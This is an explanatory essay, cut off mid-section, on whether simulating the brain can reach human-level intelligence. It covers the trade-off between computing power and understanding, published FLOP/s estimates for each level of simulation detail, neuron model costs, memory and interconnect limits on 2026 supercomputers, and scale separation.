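# Computing power versus understanding: simulating the brain as a route to human-level intelligence

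## What does the argument claim?

Brain simulation is the attempt to reproduce the workings of a brain, or of part of one, in a computer program. Neuroscientists use it mostly to test ideas about particular circuits. It also comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence, because the brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, and a program that did everything a brain does would presumably have it too. (Human-level intelligence here means performance at about the level of a capable adult across most mental tasks, whatever the mechanism and whether or not the system is conscious.)

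A program that simulates the brain could model it in fine detail, which takes an enormous amount of computing but little theory of how the brain works as a whole. It could instead replace groups of small units with single large ones, which takes far less computing but requires knowing what the large units do. The argument is that, because of this trade-off, human-level intelligence needs either a much better understanding of the brain or far more hardware.

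### Neurons, operations and levels

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. The human brain has about 86 billion of them, according to the Allen Institute, a research organisation. Each neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, which incoming signals raise or lower. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs along a thin fibre to the neuron's contacts with other cells, called synapses. A typical neuron has thousands of synapses. At most of them, the spike releases a chemical that changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. These strengths change with experience, and most neuroscientists think those changes are the main physical basis of learning.

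Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. Older texts use "ops" or "calculations per second", which are close enough to treat as equivalent when the estimates differ by factors of a thousand.

A brain simulation stores a few numbers that describe the state of each part, such as its voltage, and a rule for how that state changes when signals arrive. The computer applies the rule to every part, moves the clock forward by a small step, and repeats. To keep up with real time, it must perform roughly this many operations per second: the number of parts times the steps per second times the operations in each update. Simulating smaller parts takes more computing power because there are more of them and they usually change faster, which requires shorter steps.

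A model's level of simulation is the size of the smallest parts it represents individually. A point-neuron model treats a whole neuron as one unit that sums its inputs and fires. A compartment model is finer. It divides each neuron into electrically uniform pieces and computes the voltage in each. A population model is coarser. Its smallest unit is a group of neurons, and its state is the group's average activity. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, lists eleven levels. They run from the coarsest, functional modules like those in classic AI programs, through brain regions, populations, spiking neurons, compartments and proteins, to quantum interactions between molecules.

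Simulating a system requires choosing which level of detail to reproduce. For example, a program that imitates an old computer reproduces what the processor and memory did with the stored bits. It can ignore the currents in the circuits because the logic does not depend on the electrical details. Whether brains also have a level that can be simulated without the details beneath it is an open question.

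### The trade-off in two texts

An early version of the trade-off appears in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which tries to work out when computers would match the brain. It puts the brain's processing between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The low figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Robot-vision programs could already do the retina's edge detection, so he calculated how much computing that work takes per neuron and scaled up to the whole brain. The high figure counts the computing needed for every neuron separately, without replacing any of them with a more efficient program.

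Bostrom was explicit that his lower hardware estimate would be enough only for someone who could simulate groups of 1,000 neurons efficiently as units. Nobody in 1998 knew enough about the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that does most of its high-level processing, to simplify it as Moravec had simplified the retina. Anyone without that knowledge would have to simulate the neurons one at a time. The thousandfold gap between his two figures is, in effect, the extra computing power needed by someone who doesn't know what the groups do.

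Bostrom expected that people who knew how to model a simplified neuron, and how to wire such neurons together as the brain does, would also find replacements for whole 1,000-neuron modules that need less computing power. But if they could build those replacements only by first building a whole brain, the first human-level AI would still need the full amount of computing power. Moravec, in an essay on the website Edge, imagined a compiler that would automatically turn a neuron-level program into very efficient code with the same inputs and outputs. He added that such a compiler would surely need superhuman mental power, since it would be solving the problem of AI by itself. Automating the simplification would therefore still require understanding.

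Ten years later, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap described the trade-off across the full range of levels. The understanding needed for an accurate simulation "tends to increase radically" towards the coarser levels, while the computing power needed rises rapidly towards the finer ones. They explain that basic mechanics is well understood, the biophysics of membranes is complex, and the functions of whole brain areas are probably very many-sided. A modeller can therefore rely on textbook physics to simulate molecules, but would need a theory that nobody has yet written to simulate brain areas.

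It is easy to get the direction of this wrong. A detailed model looks like the product of deep knowledge, so one might suppose that finer simulation demands more understanding. In this argument the finer simulation is the one that *substitutes* for understanding. The roadmap has a good example. Suppose that rhythmic, synchronised firing across the brain turns out to be what binds the features of an object into one concept. A modeller who has never heard of this idea, but who gets the neurons and their connections right, will see the rhythms appear anyway, because they follow from the behaviour of the parts. The modeller needs to know how each part responds to its inputs. Why evolution arranged the parts that way can stay a mystery. (Not entirely: Sandberg and Bostrom concede that a project needs some grasp of function to tell which data matter and to test the result.)

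In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) applied the same idea to scanning and copying a brain. He expected this to need very sophisticated technologies but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

A coarser model needs less computing power but more understanding, unless its large units can be built without a theory. Someone might do this by recording what goes into and comes out of a group of neurons and adjusting a generic unit until it gives the same outputs. The fitted unit would need little computing power, and its makers might have no idea why it works.

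The two-way trade-off also leaves out measurement, since even someone with unlimited hardware could not emulate a brain without a way to scan it. According to the roadmap, fine models need massive quantities of simple information, such as the positions and types of molecules, while coarse models need a smaller amount of very complex information. Accordingly, in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene weigh better performance against the resources needed both to collect the data and to run the model.

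### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. Brain activity is computable. A computer can calculate it, or whatever a computer cannot calculate makes no difference to behaviour. The roadmap rests this on a form of the Church–Turing thesis, on which a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute anything that a physical system can. A stubborn mismatch between a well-measured nervous system and an accurate model of it would count against the premise, so the models of small animals bear on it.
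2. Some level of simulation is sufficient: a model that gets the parts right at that level also gets the behaviour right. Comparisons of simple and detailed models of the same neurons bear on this, and so does the theory of scale separation, the condition under which one can predict the behaviour of large parts without following the small ones.
3. Finer levels cost more computing. The relevant evidence is the estimates of FLOP/s for each level, together with the records of what supercomputers needed to run models the size of a mammal's brain.
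4. Coarser levels need more understanding. The best tests are animals such as worms and flies, for which researchers already have a complete wiring diagram and can find out what else a working model requires.
5. No third route to human-level intelligence exists, besides detailed simulation and a theory of the brain. AI systems that learn from data are the evidence here, along with measurements of how much computing better algorithms save.

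Once one grants that the brain is computable, the literal claim that some level of detail is sufficient requires almost no further assumptions. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly be enough, though no computer will ever run one. The important question is how coarse a model can be before it stops working. Similarly, hardly anybody doubts that more detailed models need more computing power, but people disagree about how steeply the requirement rises.

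The denial of a third route extends the argument's conclusion from brain simulation to every way of building human-level intelligence. Without it, the argument shows only that people who simulate a brain must supply either the computing power or the understanding. Neither of the two main texts asserts it. Bostrom's 1998 paper describes machines that would learn as a child does, from a suitable starting structure and rich sensory input, and suggests that this might take rather little neuroscience. His 2014 article adds two more routes: brute-force search by artificial evolution, where massive hardware could partly replace mathematical insight, and AI that programmers work out from first principles. The roadmap lists AI among the technologies that might overtake brain emulation. A reader can therefore accept everything in both texts and still reject the claim that human-level intelligence must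 come from one of the two routes.

Robin Hanson made a related point in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* He observed that a brain cannot be simpler than its cells, but the best working substitute for a brain could be simpler than the best working substitute for a cell. That would require people to find a far simpler way of producing intelligence than evolution did, and brain cells to prove hard to simplify. Anyone who denies that there is a third route is betting that no such simpler way of producing intelligence is within reach.

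Even all five premises do not deliver the conclusion without a fact about the present. Hardware must fall short at the levels that people understand well enough to model, and understanding must fall short at the levels that hardware can afford. That changes with time. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer managed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, nearly 70 times too few even for Bostrom's low figure. By October 2005, as he noted in a postscript, IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the low figure, and no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The argument predicts exactly this, since the hardware for coarse units had arrived before anyone knew what to put in them. (Plenty of other views predicted it too.)

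### Simulation and emulation

Any running model of the brain is a "simulation", but "emulation" is a narrower term, and the roadmap defines the difference formally. Suppose a system's state *x* changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and its outputs are *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It is also an emulation if it produces those outputs by the same internal process, meaning that *F* is the same rule as *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

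Taken strictly, this standard excludes brains. As few as three neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic system diverges from any copy that starts in a slightly different state. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in real brains.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model reproduces the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of its author's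 brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish whether a model is an emulation from how good an emulation it is. A model qualifies as a candidate if it meets minimum requirements for features such as wiring, cell types and plasticity (the capacity of connections to change). How faithfully it predicts a real brain is measured separately.

Outside such reports, people use terms like "brain simulator" and "brain emulation" loosely. Maximilian Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute in May 2026 that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, but in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* he denied this because their architecture differs from the brain's. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the startup Eon Systems had announced a complete emulation of a fruit fly brain in a virtual body. After a separate wave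 of fly-brain demonstrations on social media, Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly.

### Two goals

Building something as capable as a person and copying a particular person's brain require different amounts of detail. The roadmap's hierarchy of success criteria shows where the two goals diverge.

The lowest levels of the hierarchy are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete high-resolution scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is an emulation. A *functional* brain emulation runs and shows the right kind of basic activity, such as deep sleep or a waking state. A *species-generic* emulation produces the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever a human can, but does not reproduce a particular person. An *individual* emulation resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and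 skills. Beyond these, the roadmap lists three criteria that it does not examine closely: filling a social role such as a job, having the same kind of conscious experience as the original, and being the same person.

A species-generic emulation, or a system that can do a person's job, would count as human-level intelligence without having any particular person's memories. This probably affects how detailed the simulation must be. John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain takes at least a network of spiking neurons, and others there insisted on compartment models. Bostrom expected a cruder emulation, with a "distorted human-ish mind", to come before any faithful copy of a person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of his 2014 book, describes even less humanlike systems, which can do some human tasks but are otherwise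 alien.

Even a crude emulation is unnecessary if the goal is only to match the brain's capability. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom aims to capture the brain's basic principles "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way". Joseph Carlsmith, in his report on the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, likewise asks only for enough detail to replicate the brain's performance on tasks. This could greatly reduce the computing power needed. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 figures of about 10¹⁹ calculations a second to emulate the brain at the level of its synapses, but 10¹⁶ for models that do the same work as each of its regions.

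The strength of the argument also depends on the goal. If the goal is to copy one brain, the claim that there is no third route looks close to right. Behaviour alone reveals too little about what happens inside, as the diary example suggests, so somebody has to measure that brain and run a model based on the measurements. This reasoning doesn't apply if the goal is human-level capability. A system that invents a childhood might still do a capable adult's work, and evidence that copying a person requires modelling compartments or proteins would not show that doing the work requires it too.

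## How much computing does each level of detail need?

Published estimates of the computing needed to run a human brain in real time range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations a second, mostly because researchers disagree about how small the simulated parts should be. How steeply the requirement rises from one level of detail to the next determines which levels current hardware can simulate. The published tables of these figures contain a few mistakes.

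### Counting synapses

Bostrom reached his high figure by counting signals. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5 × 10³ synapses each, or 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses in all. If each synapse passes on 100 signals a second, the brain handles 5 × 10¹⁶ signals a second. At 5 bits a signal, that is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second. He gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations, which in effect counts each bit as one operation.

The figure of 100 signals a second looks too high. Zanichelli and colleagues give typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second for neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus, with averages of 10 to 20 or more in some cortical cells during tasks. Many of these recordings come from patients with electrodes in their brains. At the baseline rates, Bostrom's count would fall to somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶.

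Timing, by contrast, could raise the estimate. A hundred signals a second corresponds to a clock step of 10 milliseconds, but whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. In a note to the paper, Bostrom accepted that steps of 1 millisecond would multiply an unoptimised estimate by ten. He didn't raise his figure because the other numbers he had used already seemed too high.

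An event-driven program processes a synapse only when a spike arrives there, so the amount of computing it needs depends on the firing rate. A time-driven program updates every part of the model at every time step, regardless of the firing rate. Estimates that look contradictory often differ mainly because they are based on different kinds of program.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's low figure starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and he treated each as signalling an edge or a movement at one spot in the image. A robot-vision program needs roughly 100 instructions to detect either one, so a million detections, repeated ten times a second, take 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by size gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for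 the whole brain.

This works out to 1,000 operations per second for each of 10¹¹ neurons, compared with 2.5 million using Bostrom's synapse count. The second figure is exactly 2,500 times the first, but his rounding reduces the difference between the two bounds to a factor of 1,000.

The vision program needs less computing because it calculates the combined output of the retina's cells without simulating any of them. Scaling the result up to the whole brain assumes that a similar shortcut exists for every other piece of tissue. Bostrom had two reasons to think so. First, large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, which suggests that many of them carry the same information. Second, edge detection is a low-level task that evolution has presumably optimised well, so the cortex should, if anything, be more redundant than the retina.

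This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a single, unusually well understood piece of tissue. The cortex also stores what a person has learned, and noise in the circuits that hold this knowledge doesn't obviously mean that it can be compressed a thousandfold. The calculation also leaves out whatever the retina does besides detecting edges and movement. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, made the same kind of estimate in 1989 and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴, according to the list of older figures in Sandberg and Bostrom. He also made an estimate based on the energy that elementary neural operations consume and got about 2 × 10¹⁵, with a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

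### The ladder of levels

The roadmap gives a rough cost for most of its eleven levels. The memory column below converts its terabytes to bytes.

| Level | What the model represents | Number of parts | FLOP/s | Memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functional modules, as in classic AI | 100–1,000? | no figure | no figure |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 10⁵ regions, 10⁷ connections | no figure | 3 × 10⁷ |
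| 3 | Populations of neurons | 10⁸ populations, 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | Spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ (its factors give 10¹⁹) | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | Compartments, with voltages and currents | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 variables each | 10²² | 10¹⁶ |
| 6 | Also metabolites (small molecules that cells make and use) | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
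| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| 9 | Also where the complexes sit in the cell | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | about 10²⁶ atoms, or fewer molecules | no figure | no figure |

Multiplying the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second should reproduce each processing figure. This works for population models, where 10¹³ connections, each needing one operation per update, are updated 100 times a second, which makes 10¹⁵ operations a second.

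For spiking networks, the roadmap's table lists 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 updates a second. These multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second, but the printed total is 10¹⁸. Either 10¹⁴ connections or one operation per connection would give the printed total. The roadmap doesn't show which was intended, so 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ is the safer reading.

The entry for compartment models is ambiguous in another way. Multiplying 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps a second gives the printed total of 10²². But the table lists 1,000 operations per *millisecond* for each compartment, which would give 10²¹. It also lists 10¹⁶ entities, because each compartment has ten variables, and using that number in the first calculation gives 10²³.

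An appendix to the roadmap lists a compartment model that appears to need much less computing, at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That row seems to treat 1,200 operations per millisecond as 1,200 per second, and correcting it gives 1.2 × 10²¹. The same row also wrongly lists the memory as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, when 10¹⁵ compartments of 14 bytes each come to 1.12 × 10¹⁷. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger memory figure as the top of the roadmap's storage range.

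Sandberg and Bostrom call their numbers order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", and none of these slips changes the overall pattern. Going from populations to spiking neurons multiplies the computing needed by at least 1,000, and going from there to compartments multiplies it by roughly the same factor again, perhaps more. The largest jump is from level 9 to single molecules, a factor of 10¹³. Most of that increase comes from the number of time steps, because molecules move so fast that the program would need 10¹⁵ steps a second instead of a million.

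In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, the consensus was that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. The printed figures for the computing power these levels require span a factor of ten million. Smaller brains need less computing power, roughly in proportion to their number of synapses. A macaque has about 14 per cent as many synapses as a human and a mouse about 0.1 per cent, so a compartment model of a mouse brain would need something like 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

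A simulated brain also needs a body and surroundings. The roadmap estimates that a full body simulation would take around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a convincing environment for all the senses several times that. Together these are negligible compared with a compartment model of the brain, but they would need more computing than the brain itself if Moravec's estimate for the brain is right.

### What one neuron costs

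The ladder charges the same rough price for everything at a given level. Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist, compared particular neuron models in 2004 by counting the operations each needs per millisecond of simulated time. He also counted how many typical features of neural firing, such as bursts of spikes, each model can reproduce. These are some of his results, as Sandberg and Bostrom report them:

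| Neuron model | Firing features reproduced | Operations per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 3 | 5 |
| Izhikevich (2003) | 21 | 13 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 11 | 72 |
| Hindmarsh–Rose | 18 | 120 |
| Wilson | 15 | 180 |
| Morris–Lecar | 14 | 600 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 19 | 1,200 |

The integrate-and-fire neuron is the simplest kind of point neuron, with a single variable for its voltage. Izhikevich's model has two variables, one for the voltage and one for the neuron's recovery after a spike. He derived it from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations by keeping the geometry of their behaviour and discarding the physical mechanism, including the sodium and potassium currents. Modellers therefore can't set its parameters by measuring a cell's ion channels and have to fit the model to the way the cell fires.

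The Hodgkin–Huxley model keeps those currents. It tracks how channels in the membrane open and close as the voltage changes, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed it in 1952 from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre. In its basic form, it omits the chemistry inside the cell and the many other kinds of channel in a mammal's neurons. It also omits the cell's shape, because it treats the whole membrane as having a single voltage.

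On these figures, Izhikevich's model needs about 90 times less computing than the Hodgkin–Huxley model. That may overstate the saving. Zanichelli and colleagues, drawing on a later comparison by Skocik and Long (2014), note that Izhikevich's model behaves differently when the time step changes. At the small steps that high accuracy needs, it can require hundreds or even thousands of operations per millisecond, which is comparable to Hodgkin–Huxley. These figures measure only computing, not whether a simpler model neuron is good enough for a working brain.

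Izhikevich's counts also leave out the synapses and dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. For 10¹¹ neurons, his own model needs 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and Hodgkin–Huxley needs 1.2 × 10¹⁷. If a program also performs 10 operations on each of 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, the synapses add 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the choice of neuron model changes the total by only about 1 per cent. An event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, would need only 10¹⁶ operations a second for the synapses if each neuron fired once a second. The choice of neuron model would then change the total more than tenfold.

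Dividing a neuron into compartments multiplies the computing it needs by roughly the number of compartments. The roadmap assumes 10,000 per neuron, about one for each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues use five in the more detailed of the two scenarios for which they count operations. If each compartment runs the Hodgkin–Huxley model, five compartments for each of 10¹¹ neurons need 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, not counting synapses. This is about 2,000 times less than 10,000 compartments per neuron would need.

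Their simpler scenario uses integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The detailed one adds short-term changes in synaptic strength. By their count, one modern graphics processor (GPU) can do enough arithmetic to simulate the brain of a worm or a fly. A mouse brain needs a fairly small cluster of GPUs, and a human brain needs a very large one, though no larger than the biggest that AI companies have built. Neither scenario includes hormone-like signalling chemicals or the brain's non-neuronal cells. Both also leave out the long-term synaptic changes that learning depends on, so even the detailed emulation could not form new memories.

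### Carlsmith's estimate

In his 2020 report, Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing it would take to match the brain only in its performance on tasks, assuming the right software was available.

Carlsmith's *mechanistic method* counts what a model of the brain's mechanisms would have to compute, leaving out details that don't affect performance. It resembles Bostrom's synapse count but assumes a much lower firing rate. Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and average rates of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which means 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations each, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The *functional method*, which is Moravec's, starts with a program that can already approximate the work of one part of the brain and scales up the computing it needs to the whole brain.

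The *limit method* uses physics to estimate a ceiling on the computing needed. Erasing a bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a bound known as Landauer's principle. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Converting this into a ceiling on FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain erases at least about one bit for every operation a computer would need to match it. The *communication method*, which Carlsmith developed least, bases its estimate on how much information the brain moves around.

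He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. These probabilities are his own judgements rather than calculated results. They assume the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. His 10¹⁵ equals the roadmap's estimate for population models, but it applies to a program that does the brain's work by any means, and perhaps nobody knows how to write one.

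### Memory and the links between processors

All these figures count only arithmetic. Bostrom argued in 1998 that memory could be ignored, because computers had long offered about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and a brain simulation at the level of neurons would need less than that. The ratio has since fallen sharply. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory for 41 teraFLOP/s in 2004, or roughly a quarter of a byte for each operation per second. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes for 1.74 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second), or about 0.003 bytes. Between the two machines, arithmetic speed grew 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold.

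The speed of moving data has also fallen behind the speed of arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which processors can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

Spiking networks suffer badly from this because they do so little arithmetic on each number they fetch. When a neuron fires, the program has to find its several thousand synapses, read their strengths, and add each strength to the receiving neuron's input. Those receiving neurons are scattered across the memory of many processors. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) notes that in a large model any one processor probably holds only a few of a neuron's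 targets, so the processor reads from scattered addresses instead of neighbouring ones and spends much of its time waiting.

LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, gives a sense of the sizes involved. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe a brain simulator that they built for it. Each of its 22,680 nodes has 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 64 gigabytes of fast memory, about 13 petabytes altogether. The roadmap's spiking network, at 8 petabytes, would fit. But a time-driven program that reread all 8 petabytes every millisecond would need about 44 times the machine's combined fast-memory bandwidth, while 10¹⁹ operations a second is only about four times its peak arithmetic. (The fast memory couldn't hold the whole network anyway.)

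Arithmetic is a tighter limit than memory for the roadmap's compartment models, unlike for the simple neurons in today's largest simulations. Rereading 10¹⁶ bytes at each of 10,000 steps a second would require some 550 times LineShine's fast-memory bandwidth, while 10²² operations a second would require about 3,700 times its peak arithmetic.

Real programs skip the silent synapses, but then the links between processors become a problem. In CerebroSim's human-sized network, the average message carrying spikes from one process to others is 357 bytes. Network links reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending these messages one by one would use about 4.4 per cent of the available bandwidth. Feng and colleagues avoided much of this loss by bundling messages that were heading the same way. They also used the natural delay between a spike and its arrival to send data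 while the processors did other work. Even so, when they spread half a brain over 18,432 nodes instead of 9,216, scaling efficiency fell from 93 to 71 per cent, because there was no longer enough computation to keep the processors busy while data was being sent.

Memory also sets a minimum machine size. The full network, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, needs at least 4,608 nodes. Instead of storing a neuron's synapses, CerebroSim can regenerate them from a random-number formula whenever the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. Regeneration saves scarce memory by using more arithmetic, which is plentiful, but it works only if the connections are random and never change. A model of a particular brain, or of one that learns, has to store its synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom made the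 same objection to Izhikevich's 2005 simulation, which also generated its connections as needed.

Chips that put memory right beside the processors may help. The 2026 paper on spiking networks reports that they access memory orders of magnitude faster than chips that use external memory, whatever the pattern of reads. But each chip holds far less memory, so simulating a large brain would require a great many of them.

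### The machines of 2026

In June 2026, TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, put LineShine first, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), but the ranking's benchmark suits such machines well. It solves a dense set of equations, in which the processors reuse each number many times after fetching it. A companion benchmark solves a sparse set, with much less reuse, and LineShine runs it at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of its speed on the dense one. El Capitan slows by about as much, to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on most of LineShine's nodes, about 1 per cent of their peak, so the sparse benchmark seems a far better guide to how fast a brain simulation will run.

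LineShine's headline speed is about 2,000 times what a population model needs, according to the roadmap. It is twice what a spiking network needs by the printed figure of 10¹⁸, but only about a fifth by the corrected figure of 10¹⁹. A compartment model, at 10²², would run some 4,500 times slower than real time, so one simulated second would take about 76 minutes and one simulated day more than 12 years. That might be fast enough to test whether the model works at all, but not for it to learn anything. Each simulated second would take almost two months with metabolites included, and about ten million times the age of the universe at the level of single molecules.

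The largest machines that AI companies run don't usually appear in the TOP500. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, the original size of xAI's Colossus, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s, using numbers of lower precision than the ranking requires. That is enough for a spiking network, with a margin for inefficiency. It would also be enough for the neurons of a compartment model if each had five compartments. If each had 10,000, the cluster would fall short by a factor of about ten to a hundred, even at full theoretical speed. Whether today's hardware is enough for a compartment model therefore depends largely on how finely each neuron has to be divided.

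## When can a coarse model stand in for the detail beneath it?

A coarse model can replace a fine one if the behaviour of the large parts doesn't depend on exactly what the small parts are doing. Different aspects of a system can become uncoupled in this way when they exist on scales of size, energy or time that are orders of magnitude apart, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. The state of the large parts is then enough to predict what those parts will do next.

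A laser has scale separation. Its atoms exchange energy with an oscillating electromagnetic field, and the light forms a few patterns, called modes, that grow and decay. A simulation can follow the modes accurately without including any atoms. A computer has it too, which is why a program can imitate an old one without simulating the currents in its circuits. A turbulent fluid doesn't. Its eddies come in all sizes and feed into one another, so nobody can predict the large ones in detail without simulating the small ones. (Engineers still estimate the average drag on a wing with coarse turbulence models that they have fitted to experiments. Some averages are predictable even where the details are not.)

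Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulating the brain would be infeasible if it had no scale separation at any level between atoms and whole regions. Any model coarse enough to run would leave out small-scale influences that change what the large parts do. Understanding could also no longer substitute for computing power, since a theory would have no large units with predictable behaviour to describe. Copying a brain would then take something like the 10⁴³ operations a second of a molecular simulation. A machine that only had to match a person's abilities could still work by some other mechanism.

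In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest two likely places for a cut-off above the level of atoms. One is the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and strengths might replace the chemistry. The other is between single molecules and their concentrations, where a model might track only the concentrations. They thought it less likely that a simpler model could replace whole minicolumns, the narrow columns of neurons that run through the cortex.

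### From four variables to two

Three simplifications lead from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to Izhikevich's model, and only one of them relies on scale separation.

Hodgkin and Huxley described a patch of membrane with four variables. One is the voltage *V*. The other three are gates with values between 0 and 1: *m* measures how far the sodium channels have opened, *h* how far they remain available, and *n* how far the potassium channels have opened. The voltage follows this equation:

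*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*₁*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*₁) − *g*₂*n*⁴(*V* − *E*₂) − *g*₃(*V* − *E*₃)

Here *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge and *I* is the incoming current. The subtracted terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each *g* is the channels' maximum conductance, and each *E* is the voltage at which the corresponding current stops. Every gate also has its own equation, which describes how it moves towards a value set by the present voltage.

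The first simplification removes *m*. It settles within about half a millisecond, while *h* and *n* take several milliseconds, so the modeller can assume that *m* is always at its final value for the present voltage. This is scale separation in time, though the timescales differ by a factor of about ten rather than several orders of magnitude.

The second simplification merges *h* and *n*. Their sum stays roughly constant, so a single "recovery" variable can replace both. This is a property of these particular equations. Separate scales don't guarantee it, and a neuron with other kinds of channel may not have it.

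That leaves two variables, so the modeller can draw every possible state of the neuron as a point on a flat sheet. Whether it fires depends mostly on what happens near the threshold, where the curve of states at which the voltage stops changing is close to a parabola. Izhikevich kept the parabola and replaced the rest of the spike with a reset:

d*v*/d*t* = 0.04*v*² + 5*v* + 140 − *u* + *I*

d*u*/d*t* = *a*(*bv* − *u*)

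When *v* reaches 30 millivolts, the program sets it to *c* and adds *d* to *u*. The four constants *a* to *d* determine which kind of neuron the model imitates.

This last step discards the shape of the spike, on the assumption that all spikes are alike and only their timing matters to other cells. The model also lacks ion currents, so a modeller studying a drug that blocks potassium channels would have to work out its effect outside the model and refit the constants.

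### Is a neuron more than a point?

Both models treat the cell as having a single voltage. But in a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, the voltage differs from one dendrite to the next.

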